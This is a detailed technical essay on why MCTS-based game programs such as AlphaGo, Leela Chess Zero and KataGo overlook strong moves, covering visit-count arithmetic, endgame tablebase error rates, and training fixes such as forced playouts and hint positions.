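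AlphaGo's training makes such errors plausible. According to the AlphaGo Zero paper, the value network of the version that played Lee learned from fast games that AlphaGo played against itself. If AlphaGo misses the right follow-up to a move like the wedge in those games, the wrong side can win and the value network learns the wrong result. The rollout policy is cruder and even less likely to find a precise sequence. Both halves of the average value can therefore be wrong in the same direction, and the search corrects them only when it gets close enough to the decisive moves, which would explain a delay of eight moves.

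Someone in the control room also remarks that the search had looked 95 moves ahead, compared with the 50 or 60 that the team had called usual in game 1. This figure is the length of the longest line and does not show how many alternatives the search tried near the start of that line.

AlphaGo won game 5, but the commentator Michael Redmond thought its move 48 looked like the same sort of mistake as the one in game 4. He speculated that AlphaGo had missed the tombstone squeeze. Human players learn this manoeuvre as a pattern, but a program that calculates it from scratch has to search a long sequence of moves.

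The low prior may also explain the bad answer. Like AlphaGo Zero, AlphaGo reused the part of its tree below the move played. One of the players on the forum pointed out that this gave it a lot of earlier analysis after an expected move but very little after an unexpected one, so the minute spent on move 79 may have been almost all the analysis the position received. This explanation requires only that the wedge had few visits, not zero. Another player objected that more time would hardly have helped, because AlphaGo's assessment did not drop until move 87. The objection has some force, since AlphaGo ran new searches at moves 81, 83 and 85, each closer to the trouble, and still did not find it.

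Aja Huang, AlphaGo's lead programmer, gave another explanation in a talk at a Dutch university in June 2016. According to second-hand reports, he said that Black had been ahead until move 78, when the policy network failed to guide the search to the correct continuation. He reportedly added that DeepMind had since fixed the problem, and that the repaired program answered the wedge accurately and kept Black's advantage. Huang's explanation, like Ormerod's, is that the search looked in the wrong places, but in Huang's the neglected moves come after the wedge. The repair does not prove that he was right about the cause, since further training can improve the policy and value networks together.

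### Whether the wedge works against best play

If Black has a reply to the wedge that keeps the lead, AlphaGo's estimate of 70% may have been roughly correct, and it first went wrong at move 79. If not, AlphaGo had been overestimating its position for some time before Lee played the wedge.

The evidence favours the first possibility. Solomon, a strong amateur, argued that Black should have answered at L10, directly below the wedge, and that Lee would then have done worse. He still considered the wedge White's best move. L10 was evidently hard to see. The professional An Younggil said he had missed it while watching, and Solomon found that Gu Li and Ke Jie had not covered it when discussing the position on their video streams. Huang's report about the repaired program also supports the first possibility, but it is a developer's account of his own program and came without published variations.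 A long search from the position after L10 by a much stronger current program would be better evidence than Solomon's analysis or Huang's report.

In the film, a member of the team argues that if AlphaGo evaluated its position as winning but could not win from it, the position was not actually winning. That would follow only if AlphaGo had played perfectly afterwards, because a program can lose a position that is a win with best play if it misses the right reply.

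### Whether AlphaGo ever visited move 78

The wedge's low probability is well documented, but DeepMind has not published a visit count for it, so the claim that AlphaGo never examined the move is an inference. The 2015 settings show how uncertain that inference is.

AlphaGo estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, so White's usual replies would have averaged about −0.4 from White's side. Silver and colleagues do not specify what value the search gave a move it had not yet tried. If it counted an untried move as an even game (0), that move would have scored higher than the usual replies, and the search would have tried every legal move within roughly the first thousand simulations. If it counted an untried move as a loss (−1), it would have taken about 3 million simulations to try a reply with a prior of 0.007%. That number could fall to thousands or rise to billions, depending on how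 the temperature setting worked.

AlphaGo also had more time than its own clock shows, because it kept searching while its opponent was thinking. Commentators in the film say Lee spent seven or eight minutes before playing the wedge. Each processor thread ran about 1,000 rollouts a second, and the distributed version of AlphaGo used 1,202 processors, so 3 million simulations in that time seem achievable.

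Move 37 is also evidence against the most extreme estimates. If untried moves counted as losses and the temperature had reduced the move's prior to 1 in a million, the search would have needed about 40 billion simulations to visit it for the first time in an even position. Yet AlphaGo chose it, only three days before game 4. Unless DeepMind had changed the constant c a great deal since 2015, at least one of these assumptions is wrong.

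AlphaGo's search therefore quite plausibly visited the wedge. But if it did so fewer than about 40 times, the tree would have contained no replies to the move, and AlphaGo would have had almost no analysis to reuse when Lee played it.

Silver and colleagues published detailed search statistics for one position from an informal game against Fan Hui, including average values, visit shares and the principal variation. They left out priors below 0.1%, so the same display for game 4 would not have shown the wedge's prior. To settle the matter, DeepMind would have to release the wedge's visit counts from two searches, the one that chose move 77 and the one that ran while Lee was thinking. For L10, the better answer to the wedge, the prior, visits and average value in the search for move 79 would show whether AlphaGo neglected the move or examined it and misjudged it.

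## Leela Chess Zero on positions with known solutions

Nobody knows for certain how AlphaGo should have answered Lee's wedge, but some chess positions have a provably correct answer, either because one side can force checkmate or because computers have solved the position. Leela Chess Zero (Lc0, or simply Leela) is open source, so researchers can run it on these positions and look for where its search went wrong.

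In the notation below, K, Q, R, B and N stand for king, queen, rook, bishop and knight, x marks a capture, and + marks a check. "1.Nf6+" means that White's first move is a knight to f6 with check, and "1...Kg7" means that Black replies by moving the king to g7. A half-move is one move by one player.

### Plaskett's puzzle

The Dutch composer Gijs van Breukelen devised this position around 1970. It is named after the English grandmaster James Plaskett, who showed it to other players at a tournament in Brussels in 1987, where only the former world champion Mikhail Tal solved it. White has fewer pieces but can win by force. Van Breukelen intended a forced mate, but a flaw in his version lets Black escape it, although White still wins. Moving one black knight from g5 to h8 fixes the flaw and gives White a mate in 15.

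The solution begins 1.Nf6+ Kg7 2.Nh5+ Kg6 3.Bc2+ Kxh5 4.d8=Q. On the third move, White gives check with the bishop and leaves the knight on h5 for the black king to take. White promotes the pawn to a queen only after the king takes the knight.

In *Chess AI*, Maharaj, Polson and Turk (2021) ran Leela on the corrected puzzle. After 60 million positions, Leela had not found the mate and estimated White's chance of winning after 1.Nf6+ at about 5%. Its reported line for 1.Nf6+ matches the solution for two moves. On the third move, the line promotes the pawn without the bishop check, and it ends in a position that is clearly winning for Black.

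Leela examined the correct first move, 1.Nf6+, which had a prior of 7.4% and received 7.4% of the search, or about 4.4 million positions. Another knight move, 1.Nxe3, had a prior of 15.8% and received 92.5%. Its prior was twice as high, which cannot by itself explain twelve times as many visits, so Leela must also have found better average values after 1.Nxe3.

When Maharaj and colleagues gave Leela the first move, it found the mate after searching 5.5 million positions, only a quarter more than the 4.4 million it had already searched after 1.Nf6+. If that move had kept the same share of the original search, it would have reached 5.5 million positions when the total was about 74 million. This estimate is rough, because a new search from a later position does not divide its visits exactly as the old one did. But it suggests that Leela was not very far from the solution when the original search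 stopped.

The main obstacle was probably 3.Bc2+. White, already behind in material, also gives up a knight, and the benefit appears only at the mate, 24 half-moves later. Until the search reaches the mate, visits to the move mostly return poor values, as in the D-chain of Orseau and Munos.

Leela had probably tried 3.Bc2+ too. Its reported line passes through the position where White can play the move, so that position probably received a large share of the 4.4 million visits. With AlphaZero's constants and a gap of 0.2, only moves with priors below 0.004% remain untried after a million visits to a position. Maharaj and colleagues do not report the move's prior or visit count. If it had a prior of 1% and an average value 0.02 below the leading score, it would have received about 2,600 of the million visits, which is few for a line that requires 24 half-moves of precise play.

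Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. Its table of Leela's top five moves omits 1.Nxe3, which supposedly received 92.5% of the search. The table ranks promoting the pawn to a rook first, although Leela normally plays the move with the most visits, and all moves other than 1.Nxe3 and 1.Nf6+ together received only about 0.1% of the visits. Three moves in the table have better values than 1.Nf6+, so under PUCT each would need a prior below 0.1% to receive so few visits. That seems unlikely, since the moves other than the two knight moves share 77% of the total prior.

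The table and the visit shares may come from different runs. The figure of 7.4% also appears as both the prior of 1.Nf6+ and its share of the search, and one of the two could be a copying error. The figure of 4.4 million positions is therefore less certain than the figure of 5.5 million.

Stockfish 14 solved the puzzle, but slowly. On the original version, it put Black 2.84 pawns ahead after 77 seconds on an ordinary processor, and 1.Nf6+ was not among its top five moves. After 18 minutes it ranked 1.Nf6+ first and put White 3.99 pawns ahead. On the corrected version, it found the mate in 15 after about 24 minutes and 1.9 billion positions. Maharaj and colleagues attribute the delay to the heuristic that searches moves less deeply when they come late in the engine's ordering. They think Stockfish probably puts 3.Bc2+ near the end because other moves leave White with more material. The same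 move seems to have delayed both programs.

With the first move given, Stockfish needed to search about 500 million positions, roughly 90 times as many as Leela, but it also searches far more positions per second. Maharaj and colleagues estimate from the programs' typical speeds at an engine tournament that Leela's failed search had 34 times the computing power of Stockfish's successful one. They conclude that a broad search may still be the most robust way to build a chess engine, but a single composed puzzle is weak evidence for that.

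### A mate in five that a million positions did not reveal

Zhou and Riis (2022), in *Impartial Games*, describe a shorter mate that Leela missed, in a position from a game between Leela and Stockfish 12. White can force mate in five, starting with a move to c2. Leela's network gave that move a prior of 16.5%, the second highest, behind a check on a5 with 35.9%. Its estimates of White's winning chances after the two moves were close, at 63.5% and 64.5%. Yet Leela searched more than a million positions without finding the mate. They say alpha-beta search would typically find such a mate almost instantly.

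They call this a "blind spot", in which the search entirely misses a critical move. If they mean the first move, a simple calculation contradicts them. With AlphaZero's constants, a move with a prior of 16.5% gets its first visit within about ten simulations, even if the program counts untried moves as losses. After a million simulations, it would have about 1,300 visits even if every visit returned a loss, and about 17,000 if its average were 0.05 below the leading score. Leela's constants differ, but no reasonable setting would leave such a move unvisited.

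In another position from the same paper, White can mate in two by giving up the queen on g8 and then mating with the knight. The network gave the queen move a prior of 16.0%, almost the same as the move to c2, and gave a different move 60.7%. Leela switched to the queen move after 11 positions and found the mate after 15. The prior at the root therefore does not explain why Leela solved this position and failed in the other.

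The failure must be deeper in the tree. Suppose the move to c2 had 17,000 visits and Black's most likely reply had 10,000 of them. After that reply, with a gap of 0.2, the search would not try any White follow-up with a prior below about 0.12%. A few half-moves later, at a position with perhaps 200 visits, the threshold would be about 1.1%. If one of White's mating moves had a prior below the threshold at its position, the search would not have found it.

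Failing to find White's mating move against a single defence can be enough for the search to miss the mate. White needs an answer to every defence, and the search favours the defence that works best for Black. If it has found White's mating moves against all defences but one, it gives that defence more and more visits, and the average value of White's first move stays well below a win.

Zhou and Riis publish only the priors and values from before the search, for four root moves, and give no visit counts at the root or along the mating line. Their table therefore cannot show whether the search never examined moves in the mating line or the network misjudged positions that the search did reach. The priors and visit counts of White's later moves in that line would show which happened.

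### How a neglected reply inflates a well-searched move

In both of these puzzles, Leela failed to follow up White's own moves, so it underestimated a winning first move. When a search neglects a reply by the opponent, it makes a bad move look good instead, as may have happened to AlphaGo before Lee's wedge. Some search numbers are available for a game Leela lost to Stockfish in January 2021, in the final of an engine championship.

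Sadler (2021), in *Anatomy of a blunder*, analysed the game with his own copy of Leela, which ran on weaker hardware and differed somewhat from the tournament version. The trouble began when Leela, playing Black, moved its king into the corner with 78...Kh8. Stockfish ranked the rook move 78...Rf4 higher. Of the 64.2 million positions Leela searched on Sadler's computer, 63.5 million (98.9%) followed 78...Kh8 and 0.1% followed 78...Rf4. Leela's expected score for Black after 78...Kh8 was 45.1%, counting a draw as half a win.

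White answered with the bishop move 79.Bd3, which Sadler's copy had ranked only 14th among the likely replies. It had searched the move briefly, then dropped it because of 79...Nb5. When Sadler entered 79.Bd3 and ran the search for 16.2 million positions, it found that 79...Nb5 loses to a knight sacrifice, and Black's expected score fell to 27.9%. The earlier search had therefore overestimated 78...Kh8 by about 17 percentage points, even though almost all of that search had gone into 78...Kh8.

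In the game, Leela made a worse mistake two moves later, with 80...Bd7. The refutation was another version of the knight sacrifice, 81.Nf5. Sadler's copy did examine this move but set it aside after about 16,000 positions, because it had found a defence that ends with 83...Rfg8. White can then sacrifice the queen with 84.Qg5. If Black takes it, White mates two moves later.

An auditor who looked one level below 80...Bd7 would find White's best reply with a fair number of visits and a poor value for White, and might conclude that Leela had refuted that reply. The missing move, 84.Qg5, comes six half-moves later. Sadler suspects that the network gave it a low prior because giving away a queen is rarely good. He does not report the prior, but the arithmetic makes this plausible. Even if all 16,000 positions had come from that branch, a search with AlphaZero's constants and a gap of 0.2 would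 not have tried moves with priors below about 0.09%. With 500 visits, the threshold would be about 0.7%.

More time would have helped Leela. In the game, it spent ten seconds on 80...Bd7 and searched 1.8 million positions. Sadler's copy evaluated 81.Nf5 as strong after searching 8.4 million positions, which he estimates would have taken the tournament version about a minute.

### How often Leela errs in solved endgames

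Plaskett's puzzle and the mate in five became examples because Leela failed on them, so they can't be used to estimate how common such failures are. Researchers can measure a failure rate by checking each of Leela's choices against endgame tablebases, which record the result with best play for every legal position with up to seven pieces, including the kings.

Haque (2021), in *On the Road to Perfection?*, a master's thesis at the University of Alberta, tested Leela on about 20.7 million positions with three or four pieces. Haque selected types of endgame in which both outcomes occur often enough to be interesting, and kept only positions where at least one legal move would spoil the result. Leela chose one move in each position. A move counted as a mistake if it turned a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss, but not if it only delayed a win.

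Haque ran Leela on a single thread to make its choices reproducible. To make Leela follow AlphaZero's selection rule, Haque also switched off smart pruning, a default setting that stops the search from spending visits on less promising moves. The main network was the strongest of Leela's T60 series up to May 2021. For comparison, Haque used a network from the same series that had received only 60 updates from random play.

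A further test used one of the harder five-piece endgames, king, queen and rook against king and queen. Haque drew a random 1% of its positions, which left 830,716 after the same filtering. Adding up Haque's counts for the smaller endgames gives these error rates:

| Endgames and network | No search | 400 simulations | 800 simulations | 1,600 simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three pieces, strong network | 0.009% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
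| Four pieces, strong network | 0.23% | 0.0035% | 0.0012% | 0.0004% |
| Five pieces, strong network | 1.86% | 0.086% | 0.052% | 0.028% |
| Four pieces, weak network | 10.0% | 0.83% | 0.56% | 0.39% |

"No search" means Leela played the move with the highest prior. With four pieces, a search of 400 simulations removed more than 98% of the strong network's mistakes, and at 1,600 simulations 89 mistakes remained among 20.6 million positions. The weak network with 1,600 simulations made more mistakes than the strong network without search.

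The error rates rise steeply with the number of pieces. At 1,600 simulations, the rate in the five-piece endgame was about 65 times the rate in the four-piece endgames. But the five-piece result comes from a single endgame, which Haque chose partly because it is difficult for people, so extending the trend to a full board would be guesswork. The rates also give equal weight to every position in the set, while real games reach some positions far more often than others. In actual play, Leela can also consult the tablebases.

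Distance to checkmate explains only part of the difficulty. Without search, the network's error rate was higher at distances that few positions have, even when the mate was close. A search of 400 simulations corrected most of the mistakes at short distances, but some remained at longer ones. Yet in the longest win in the five-piece endgame, 131 half-moves from mate, the network's first choice was correct and the search kept that move throughout.

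Haque did not count how many mistakes involved a winning move that the search never visited. Unvisited winning moves are probably rarer in these endgames than in middlegames, because the prior is divided among fewer legal moves. In all the worked examples where Leela chose the wrong move, the published priors of the winning moves were at least 7%, high enough for the search to visit them early.

### Search that fails to correct the network or makes it worse

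A conference paper by Haque, Wei and Müller, also titled *On the Road to Perfection?*, discusses four of these examples. In one, White has a pawn close to promotion and must move the king out of check from a rook. Two king moves win, but Kc3 only draws. The network overestimated the position after Kc3, and Leela preferred that move until about 12,000 simulations. Neglect at the root did not cause this error, since the three moves had similar priors, between 28% and 32%.

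The winning move Kd3 had overtaken Kc3 in average value by about 6,000 simulations, but it needed another 6,000 to catch up in visits. If the search had stopped between those two points, Leela would have played Kc3, and the record would have shown Kd3 with a higher average value but fewer visits. When both moves have thousands of visits, an auditor should treat that pattern as a sign that the search was about to change its choice.

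In other positions, the network's first choice was right and the search replaced it with a mistake. Haque lists 19 four-piece positions in which the raw policy was correct and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. These are about a fifth of the 89 mistakes that remained at 1,600 simulations. The five-piece sample contains 27 such positions, out of roughly 230 remaining mistakes.

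One of the 19 is a race between two pawns. White wins by advancing the pawn to d4, while the king move Kb3 only draws. The priors are almost equal, at 35.6% for d4 and 34.8% for Kb3. After d4, both sides promote to a queen, and White then gives a series of checks that wins Black's new queen. The network's value stays close to a draw until after the last of these checks, on the 15th half-move of the line, when it jumps to 0.99 on a scale from −1 to 1.

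The search reached those positions after about 2,200 simulations, and the average value of the pawn move then rose sharply. Leela played the move from about 2,700 simulations onwards. Although the pawn move had hundreds of visits, its average came from positions that the network evaluated as near-draws until the search reached the final checks. An omission 14 half-moves below the root can therefore decide the choice between two well-visited moves.

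Leela took far longer to recover in a position from the five-piece endgame where two moves win and three others draw. Both the prior and the network's value favoured one of the winning moves, the rook move Re5, and the search chose it for the first 36 simulations. The search then switched to a drawing king move, and later to a different drawing king move. It chose a winning move again only after 80,187 simulations, and this time it was the other one. In between, the search gave a worse move than Leela would have played with no search at all.

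Haque attributes these failures to the growing weight of the average value as visits accumulate. If the network's values are wrong in the same direction throughout a large part of the tree, averaging more of them does not remove the error. Haque and colleagues add that deep search eventually overcame the problem in the endgames they analysed, but a program limited to 800 or 1,600 simulations per move would play the wrong move before that happened.

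### Later versions of Leela

These results all date from 2021 or 2022, and Haque's strong network and the one in *Impartial Games* both come from the T60 series. In a 2023 follow-up from the University of Alberta, *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, Sadmine, Husna and Müller tested Leela 0.29.0 and Stockfish 15.1 on endgames with three to five pieces. Without search, Leela made mistakes in 1.32% of winning positions and 1.07% of drawn ones, compared with 1.47% and 1.67% for Stockfish's network.

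Sadmine and colleagues then let both programs search up to 400 positions in three endgames. They tested won and drawn positions with king and rook against king and pawn, only won positions with king and rook against king and rook, and only drawn positions with king and queen against king and rook. Both programs made far fewer mistakes with search, and Leela still made fewer than Stockfish. The comparison is narrow because 400 positions is very few for Stockfish, which normally examines millions per second.

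The newer version did not do better than Haque's network on the endgames that both studies tested. With king and rook against king and rook, the raw policy made mistakes in 0.34% of positions in 2023, compared with 0.01% in 2021. This does not mean Leela had become worse, because Sadmine and colleagues do not name the network they used, and they set both programs to an Elo rating of 2850 to make their strengths comparable. However, they included positions where no legal move could spoil the result, which should have lowered the error rate.

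Leela has developed further since then, and *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025) describes it as still competing at the highest level of computer chess. But tournament strength is a poor guide to these errors, because the Leela of 2021 made them when it was also among the strongest programs in the world. Haque's thesis prints all 46 positions in which search overruled a correct first choice, and testing a current version on them with 1,600 simulations each would take very little computing time.

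## KataGo's blind spots and the training that preserves or repairs them

When a search neglects a strong move during self-play, the network trains on the result and learns to give that move a lower prior, which makes later searches more likely to neglect it too. KataGo is useful for studying this loop because its developer, David Wu, has published his methods for countering it, and users have reported errors that persisted despite them.

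### How a visit count of zero lowers the prior

AlphaZero's policy output learns to predict each root move's share of the visits. Trudeau and Bowling (2023), in *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement*, write this part of the training loss as

−Σ π(a) · log p(a)

where π(a) is the move's share of the visits and p(a) is the probability the network gives it. An unvisited move has π = 0, so its own term vanishes. Its prior falls anyway, because the priors must add up to one and the loss shrinks when the visited moves get more of the total. This creates a loop:

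1. The search runs out of budget before the move's exploration bonus closes the gap to the leading score. With AlphaZero's constants, 800 simulations and a gap of 0.2, this happens to any move with a prior under about 0.55%.
2. The move gets a training target of zero.
3. Training lowers the move's prior.
4. The next time the program meets the position, or one like it, the move has to wait longer. If its prior has dropped from 0.4% to 0.2%, the first visit comes after about 4,700 simulations instead of 1,400.

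Training better preserves the priors of moves that the search visits. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, the paper that introduced KataGo, Wu (2019) points out that when all moves have the same average value, PUCT spreads its visits roughly in proportion to the priors. Training on those visits leaves the priors roughly unchanged. But a move whose proportional share is less than one visit usually gets none, and its prior drops even if the move is as good as the others.

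The training loop cannot push a prior to zero. The gradient on the network's raw score for a move equals the move's prior minus its target. An unvisited move has a target of zero, so the gradient shrinks along with the prior. The network also uses the same weights in every position, so the prior can recover if the network learns elsewhere that a similar move is good. Most unvisited moves in Go are bad anyway, and giving them low priors lets the search go deep.

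The value network may also misjudge the positions that follow an unvisited move. Self-play never chooses a move with zero visits, so those positions enter the training data only if another order of moves leads to them. When a later search does try the move, a mistakenly low evaluation on the first visit can keep the search from visiting it again.

### How far root noise breaks the loop

KataGo mixes noise into its root priors in the same proportions as AlphaGo Zero, three quarters network prior and one quarter noise. It uses a Dirichlet distribution to divide the noise randomly among the legal moves. A smaller distribution parameter concentrates the noise on fewer moves. The parameter is 0.03 on an empty 19×19 board, and KataGo raises it as the number of legal moves falls.

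During self-play, KataGo adds noise only on turns that get a full search. It chooses a random quarter of turns for this, with a limit of 600 positions per search early in Wu's main training run and 1,000 later. The other turns get a fast search of 100 to 200 positions. Only the turns with a full search go into the training data.

Suppose a strong move has a prior of 0.1% on a nearly empty board, and KataGo runs a full search of 1,000 simulations. Wu sets c to 1.1, so c · √N reaches about 35. While the noise is on, KataGo's first-play value at the root is the current evaluation of the position. If the favourite's score is 0.04 above that, on a scale from −1 to 1, the search tries moves with priors above about 0.11%. In roughly nine searches out of ten, the noise adds less than 0.05 percentage points to the move's prior. Mixing in the noise also cuts the network's prior by a quarter, so the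 move's prior typically ends up near 0.08% and the move stays unvisited.

In about one full search in 110, or one turn in 440, the noise raises the move's prior to 2% or more, which is easily enough for the search to visit it. Few positions recur exactly after the opening, so the network has to learn from similar shapes in different games. If a shape turns up in 10,000 full searches, the noise would raise the move's prior this far in about 90 of them. If it turns up in only 50, this will more likely than not never happen.

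The noise also affects only the first move of a combination. If a root move gets seven visits, c · √N in the position after it is below 3. Away from the root, KataGo sets the first-play value up to 0.2 below the position's evaluation, so the search would not try a follow-up with a prior under about 7%. When the root move is good only because of such a follow-up, the search visits the root move but undervalues it.

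The follow-up gets its own share of noise only if the program plays the move before it in the actual game. But after the randomised opening moves of a self-play game, AlphaZero plays the most-visited move, so it will not play a move that noise has given only a handful of visits.

Adding more noise has a drawback, because the extra visits mostly go to bad moves and AlphaZero trains its network to predict how visits are distributed. *Policy improvement by planning with Gumbel*, a paper that redesigns AlphaZero's search for small budgets, argues that adding noise to the priors "does not ensure a policy improvement", so the network may learn from a search that did worse than the network alone.

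### Forced playouts and policy target pruning

Wu noticed in informal tests that a good move could get a visit from the noise and still go undiscovered, because its first evaluation was poor and the search did not return to it. KataGo therefore sets a minimum for every root move that has at least one visit:

minimum visits = √(2 · P · total visits)

P includes the noise. While a move has fewer visits than this minimum, the search treats its PUCT score as infinite and visits it next. Wu calls these visits forced playouts, since KataGo calls a simulation a playout. Quadrupling the number of simulations only doubles the minimum, so a bad move's share of the visits shrinks as the search goes on. The rule applies only to moves that have already been visited at least once.

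Since most noise moves are bad, Wu did not want the network to learn from the forced visits. Before storing the training target, KataGo applies policy target pruning. It takes the move with the most visits as a reference and subtracts visits from each other move, up to that other move's own forced minimum. It stops subtracting from a move when a further subtraction would raise the move's PUCT score to that of the reference move, with the average values held fixed. KataGo also removes the last visit from any move that has only one left.

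The table below applies both rules to three invented moves in a search of 1,000 simulations. Each move has a prior of 2% after the noise is added, and they differ only in average value.

| Average value below the leading score | Visits under PUCT alone | Visits with forced playouts | Visits left in the training target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.30 | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| 0.02 | 34 | 34 | 34 |

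The move in the last row turned out to be nearly as good as the favourite and keeps all its visits, so its prior will rise. The move in the first row had seven visits, but its training target is zero.

KataGo's training target therefore omits some of what the search examined. A zero can mean that the search never tried a move, or that it tried the move several times and rejected it. About three quarters of turns have no target because KataGo gave them only a fast search. An auditor who wants to know which moves the search visited needs the visit counts from before pruning.

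Wu tested the two methods together by training a version of KataGo without them for about two days. With the same amount of computation, this version reached 1,276 Elo, compared with 1,329 for the full program. It needed about 1.25 times as much training as the full program to reach the same rating. The difference was small early on and grew later. Because Wu removed both methods at once, the test does not show how much each contributes. It also measures playing strength, not how many strong moves the network overlooks.

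Wu also shows that networks trained with both methods give lower priors to many bad moves near the edge of the board. This may also make it harder to discover the few unlikely moves that are good. In AlphaZero, visits caused by noise regularly enter the targets and keep the priors of unlikely moves from falling very far. Pruning removes most of this effect, so KataGo depends more on its forced visits to find the good ones.

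### A ladder that 500,000 playouts misread

One error that remained after this training involves a ladder, a chase in which one player keeps threatening to capture the other's stones as they flee across the board. The chase succeeds unless the fleeing stones reach a friendly stone or another tactic breaks the ladder. In *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, the forum user sunshower (2021) describes a position from a KataGo match against Leela Zero, another Go program. KataGo, playing Black, chose a losing move that relied on a ladder that does not work.

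The user found the position around June 2021 and waited to see whether further training would correct the error. In December, KataGo's highest-rated network of that size still recommended the losing move after more than 500,000 playouts. According to the same post, the last network of KataGo's previous training run handled the ladder correctly, so training may have introduced the error. But with only one position, chance differences between networks are an equally plausible explanation.

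KataGo's network receives inputs that mark stones capturable in a ladder. Those inputs cover only the position being evaluated and the two turns before it, so they help only once the search gets close to the ladder. Wu replied in the thread that KataGo was misreading a deep tactic that breaks the ladder, and called this "not exactly a blind spot, just some misreading". Nobody posted visit counts for the moves in that tactic, so the search may have neglected one of them, or it may have reached the right position and misjudged it.

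### Training from chosen positions

Wu also wrote that he would see whether the ladder position could serve as a training sample. A few months earlier, in *KataGo 1.9.0 released!*, he had explained the procedure on the same forum under his username, lightvector (2021). Every month or so, he fed game files into the training process, and KataGo started self-play games from positions in them. If a file contained a move that KataGo had overlooked, and the move did well in those games, the network learned it from the results.

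This avoids the loop because the overlooked move is already on the board when the game begins. The value network trains on the results of these games, so later searches that reach the position can return a better value for the move. A search that starts from the position before the move must still visit the move once to get that value.

KataGo has a more direct way to give a move that first visit. *Experimental Neural Nets*, the notes to a set of KataGo networks released after version 1.4.0, describes "hint" positions, which come with a suggested move that might be unexpectedly good. KataGo makes sure that this move receives noise and a deeper search. It still evaluates the move by its own search and self-play, so a bad suggestion should not gain a high prior.

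Between 5% and 10% of the training data for these networks came from outside positions, some with hints. One aim was to improve KataGo's play in the flying dagger, a very complicated opening sequence. According to the notes, the new networks may be slightly weaker against earlier KataGo networks, perhaps because they had to learn shapes that rarely arise in such games. A rating based only on games between KataGo networks would not reflect the benefit of learning those shapes.

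Trudeau and Bowling tested a more general version of the idea, without hand-picked positions. Their program, Go-Exploit, starts many self-play games from an archive of earlier positions. One variant fills the archive with positions that the search examined but the game may never have reached. Root noise then acts throughout the game tree. The games are also shorter, so the value network gets more independent results for the same effort. In Connect Four and 9×9 Go, Go-Exploit learned faster than AlphaZero, and its way of choosing starting positions did better than KataGo's. They measured win rates, not how many neglected moves the method recovered.

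KataGo's *Extra Networks* page lists a network from October 2023 that trained for a few months only on 9×9 positions, including large trees of positions that the main networks had badly misjudged. It helped build KataGo's 9×9 opening book, a stored tree of analysed positions. According to the same page, a privately trained network from 2024 may lack some fixes for blind spots, because work on them continued through 2025.

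KataGo's books almost certainly contain several mistaken evaluations, according to its own book site. Most lines that counted as draws stayed the same in a much larger 2026 version of the 9×9 books, but *KataGo 9x9 Opening Books update* (2026) reports that the evaluations of some other variations changed a great deal.

### A week of training on one problem

The most narrowly focused repair on record targeted problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713. Many players consider it the hardest Go problem ever composed. Its solution depends on unusual shapes and on fights where a single point can decide the result, and some early choices don't matter until 100 moves later. Earlier programs, including the June 2019 version of KataGo, missed many of the key moves.

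In a post on the blog of his employer, Jane Street, Wu describes how he trained KataGo on the problem for a week with 28 graphics processors. He started from his strongest network. The self-play games began from a mixture of positions:

| Starting position | Share of games |
|---|---|
| Ordinary games | about 30% |
| The problem's initial position | about 12% |
| Positions from variations of the problem | about 58% |

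The variations came from earlier human solutions and from lines that KataGo preferred in the first days of training. Wu did not tell the program which moves people thought best. He adjusted the compensation points in each game to KataGo's current estimate of a fair value, so that losing one or two points could be enough to lose the game. KataGo also trained more often on positions where its priors differed strongly from the search's visits. This speeds up learning when the search has found a move with a low prior, but it has no effect on moves the search never tried.

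During the week, KataGo rediscovered most of the surprising tactics that people had found, though it found one of the strangest, a move known as the guzumi, only in the last few days. It also proposed three new moves in the main line. Black wins by 3 points in the best known human solution, but White wins by 1 or 2 in KataGo's line. Early human analysis seemed to support the new moves, but the problem remained unsolved.

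In some variations the network's estimates were still far off compared with a deeper search, and in others it needed tens of thousands of playouts to settle on what seemed to be the right move. A user called Friday9i later trained a larger network on the problem for almost a year. According to *Extra Networks*, such networks and extensive human analysis led to further significant discoveries.

Wu calls the experiment informal. Most of the games began inside known variations, so it does not show whether KataGo could have found the guzumi by training only from the initial position. He leaves open whether KataGo would explore enough in that case to avoid getting stuck. Success on this one problem took a week of full-scale training, and Wu asks whether any method that needs less compute could make a program good at constructed problems in general.

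### Go endgames with exact solutions

Nobody knows for certain which moves are correct in problem 120. *Analysing KATAGO* (Husna and Müller, 2025) avoids this difficulty by using endgames that a program can solve exactly. In these positions, safe stones divide the board into small separate areas. The program analyses each area and combines the results to find every winning move.

Their hardest test consists of 22 composed problems in which White can win by half a point, along with modified versions that separate the areas more clearly. They made easier sets by following correct play from some of the problems and by removing parts of another. They averaged five runs of each test. With the stronger of their two networks, KataGo chose a correct move at these rates:

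| Positions | Number | No search | 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 58.2% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 61.8% | 77.3% |
| Positions from perfect play | 126 | 94.3% | 98.3% |
| Reduced versions of one problem | 371 | 99.6% | 99.7% |

The last two sets are easier partly because many of their positions have four to ten winning moves. Husna and Müller then doubled the search ten times, up to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but reached only about 60% on the original and modified problems. The strong network improved at first and then got worse. Each set has 22 problems, so one problem changes the rate by 4.5 percentage points and the size of the decline is uncertain. Even so, a thousand times more search should have helped if low priors were the only obstacle.

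In the problem labelled C.3, the only winning move is K1. KataGo's network gave a high prior to one losing move, J13, and a low prior to another, F11. The search gradually shifted from J13 to F11, and after 25,600 visits almost all new visits went to F11. It had overcome a low prior but settled on a losing move. K1's value rose and then fell during the search, which shows that the search did visit it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stayed below 40% for every move, including K1.

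In another problem, KataGo chose a winning move, P9, after about 1,600 visits but later switched to C5, which loses. It gave high estimates to both winning and losing moves, so a longer search had little basis for telling them apart. Husna and Müller suggest measuring how well the estimates separate the two, since good estimates should approach 100% for winning moves and 0% for losing ones.

The errors may come from what self-play rewards. When several moves win, self-play does little to teach the network which of them gains the most, but the network needs that knowledge when only one move wins. Husna and Müller also checked whether KataGo chose the locally most valuable move in positions where the solver could identify one. On reduced versions of one problem, KataGo with 100 visits always found a winning move but found the most valuable one only 73.8% of the time.

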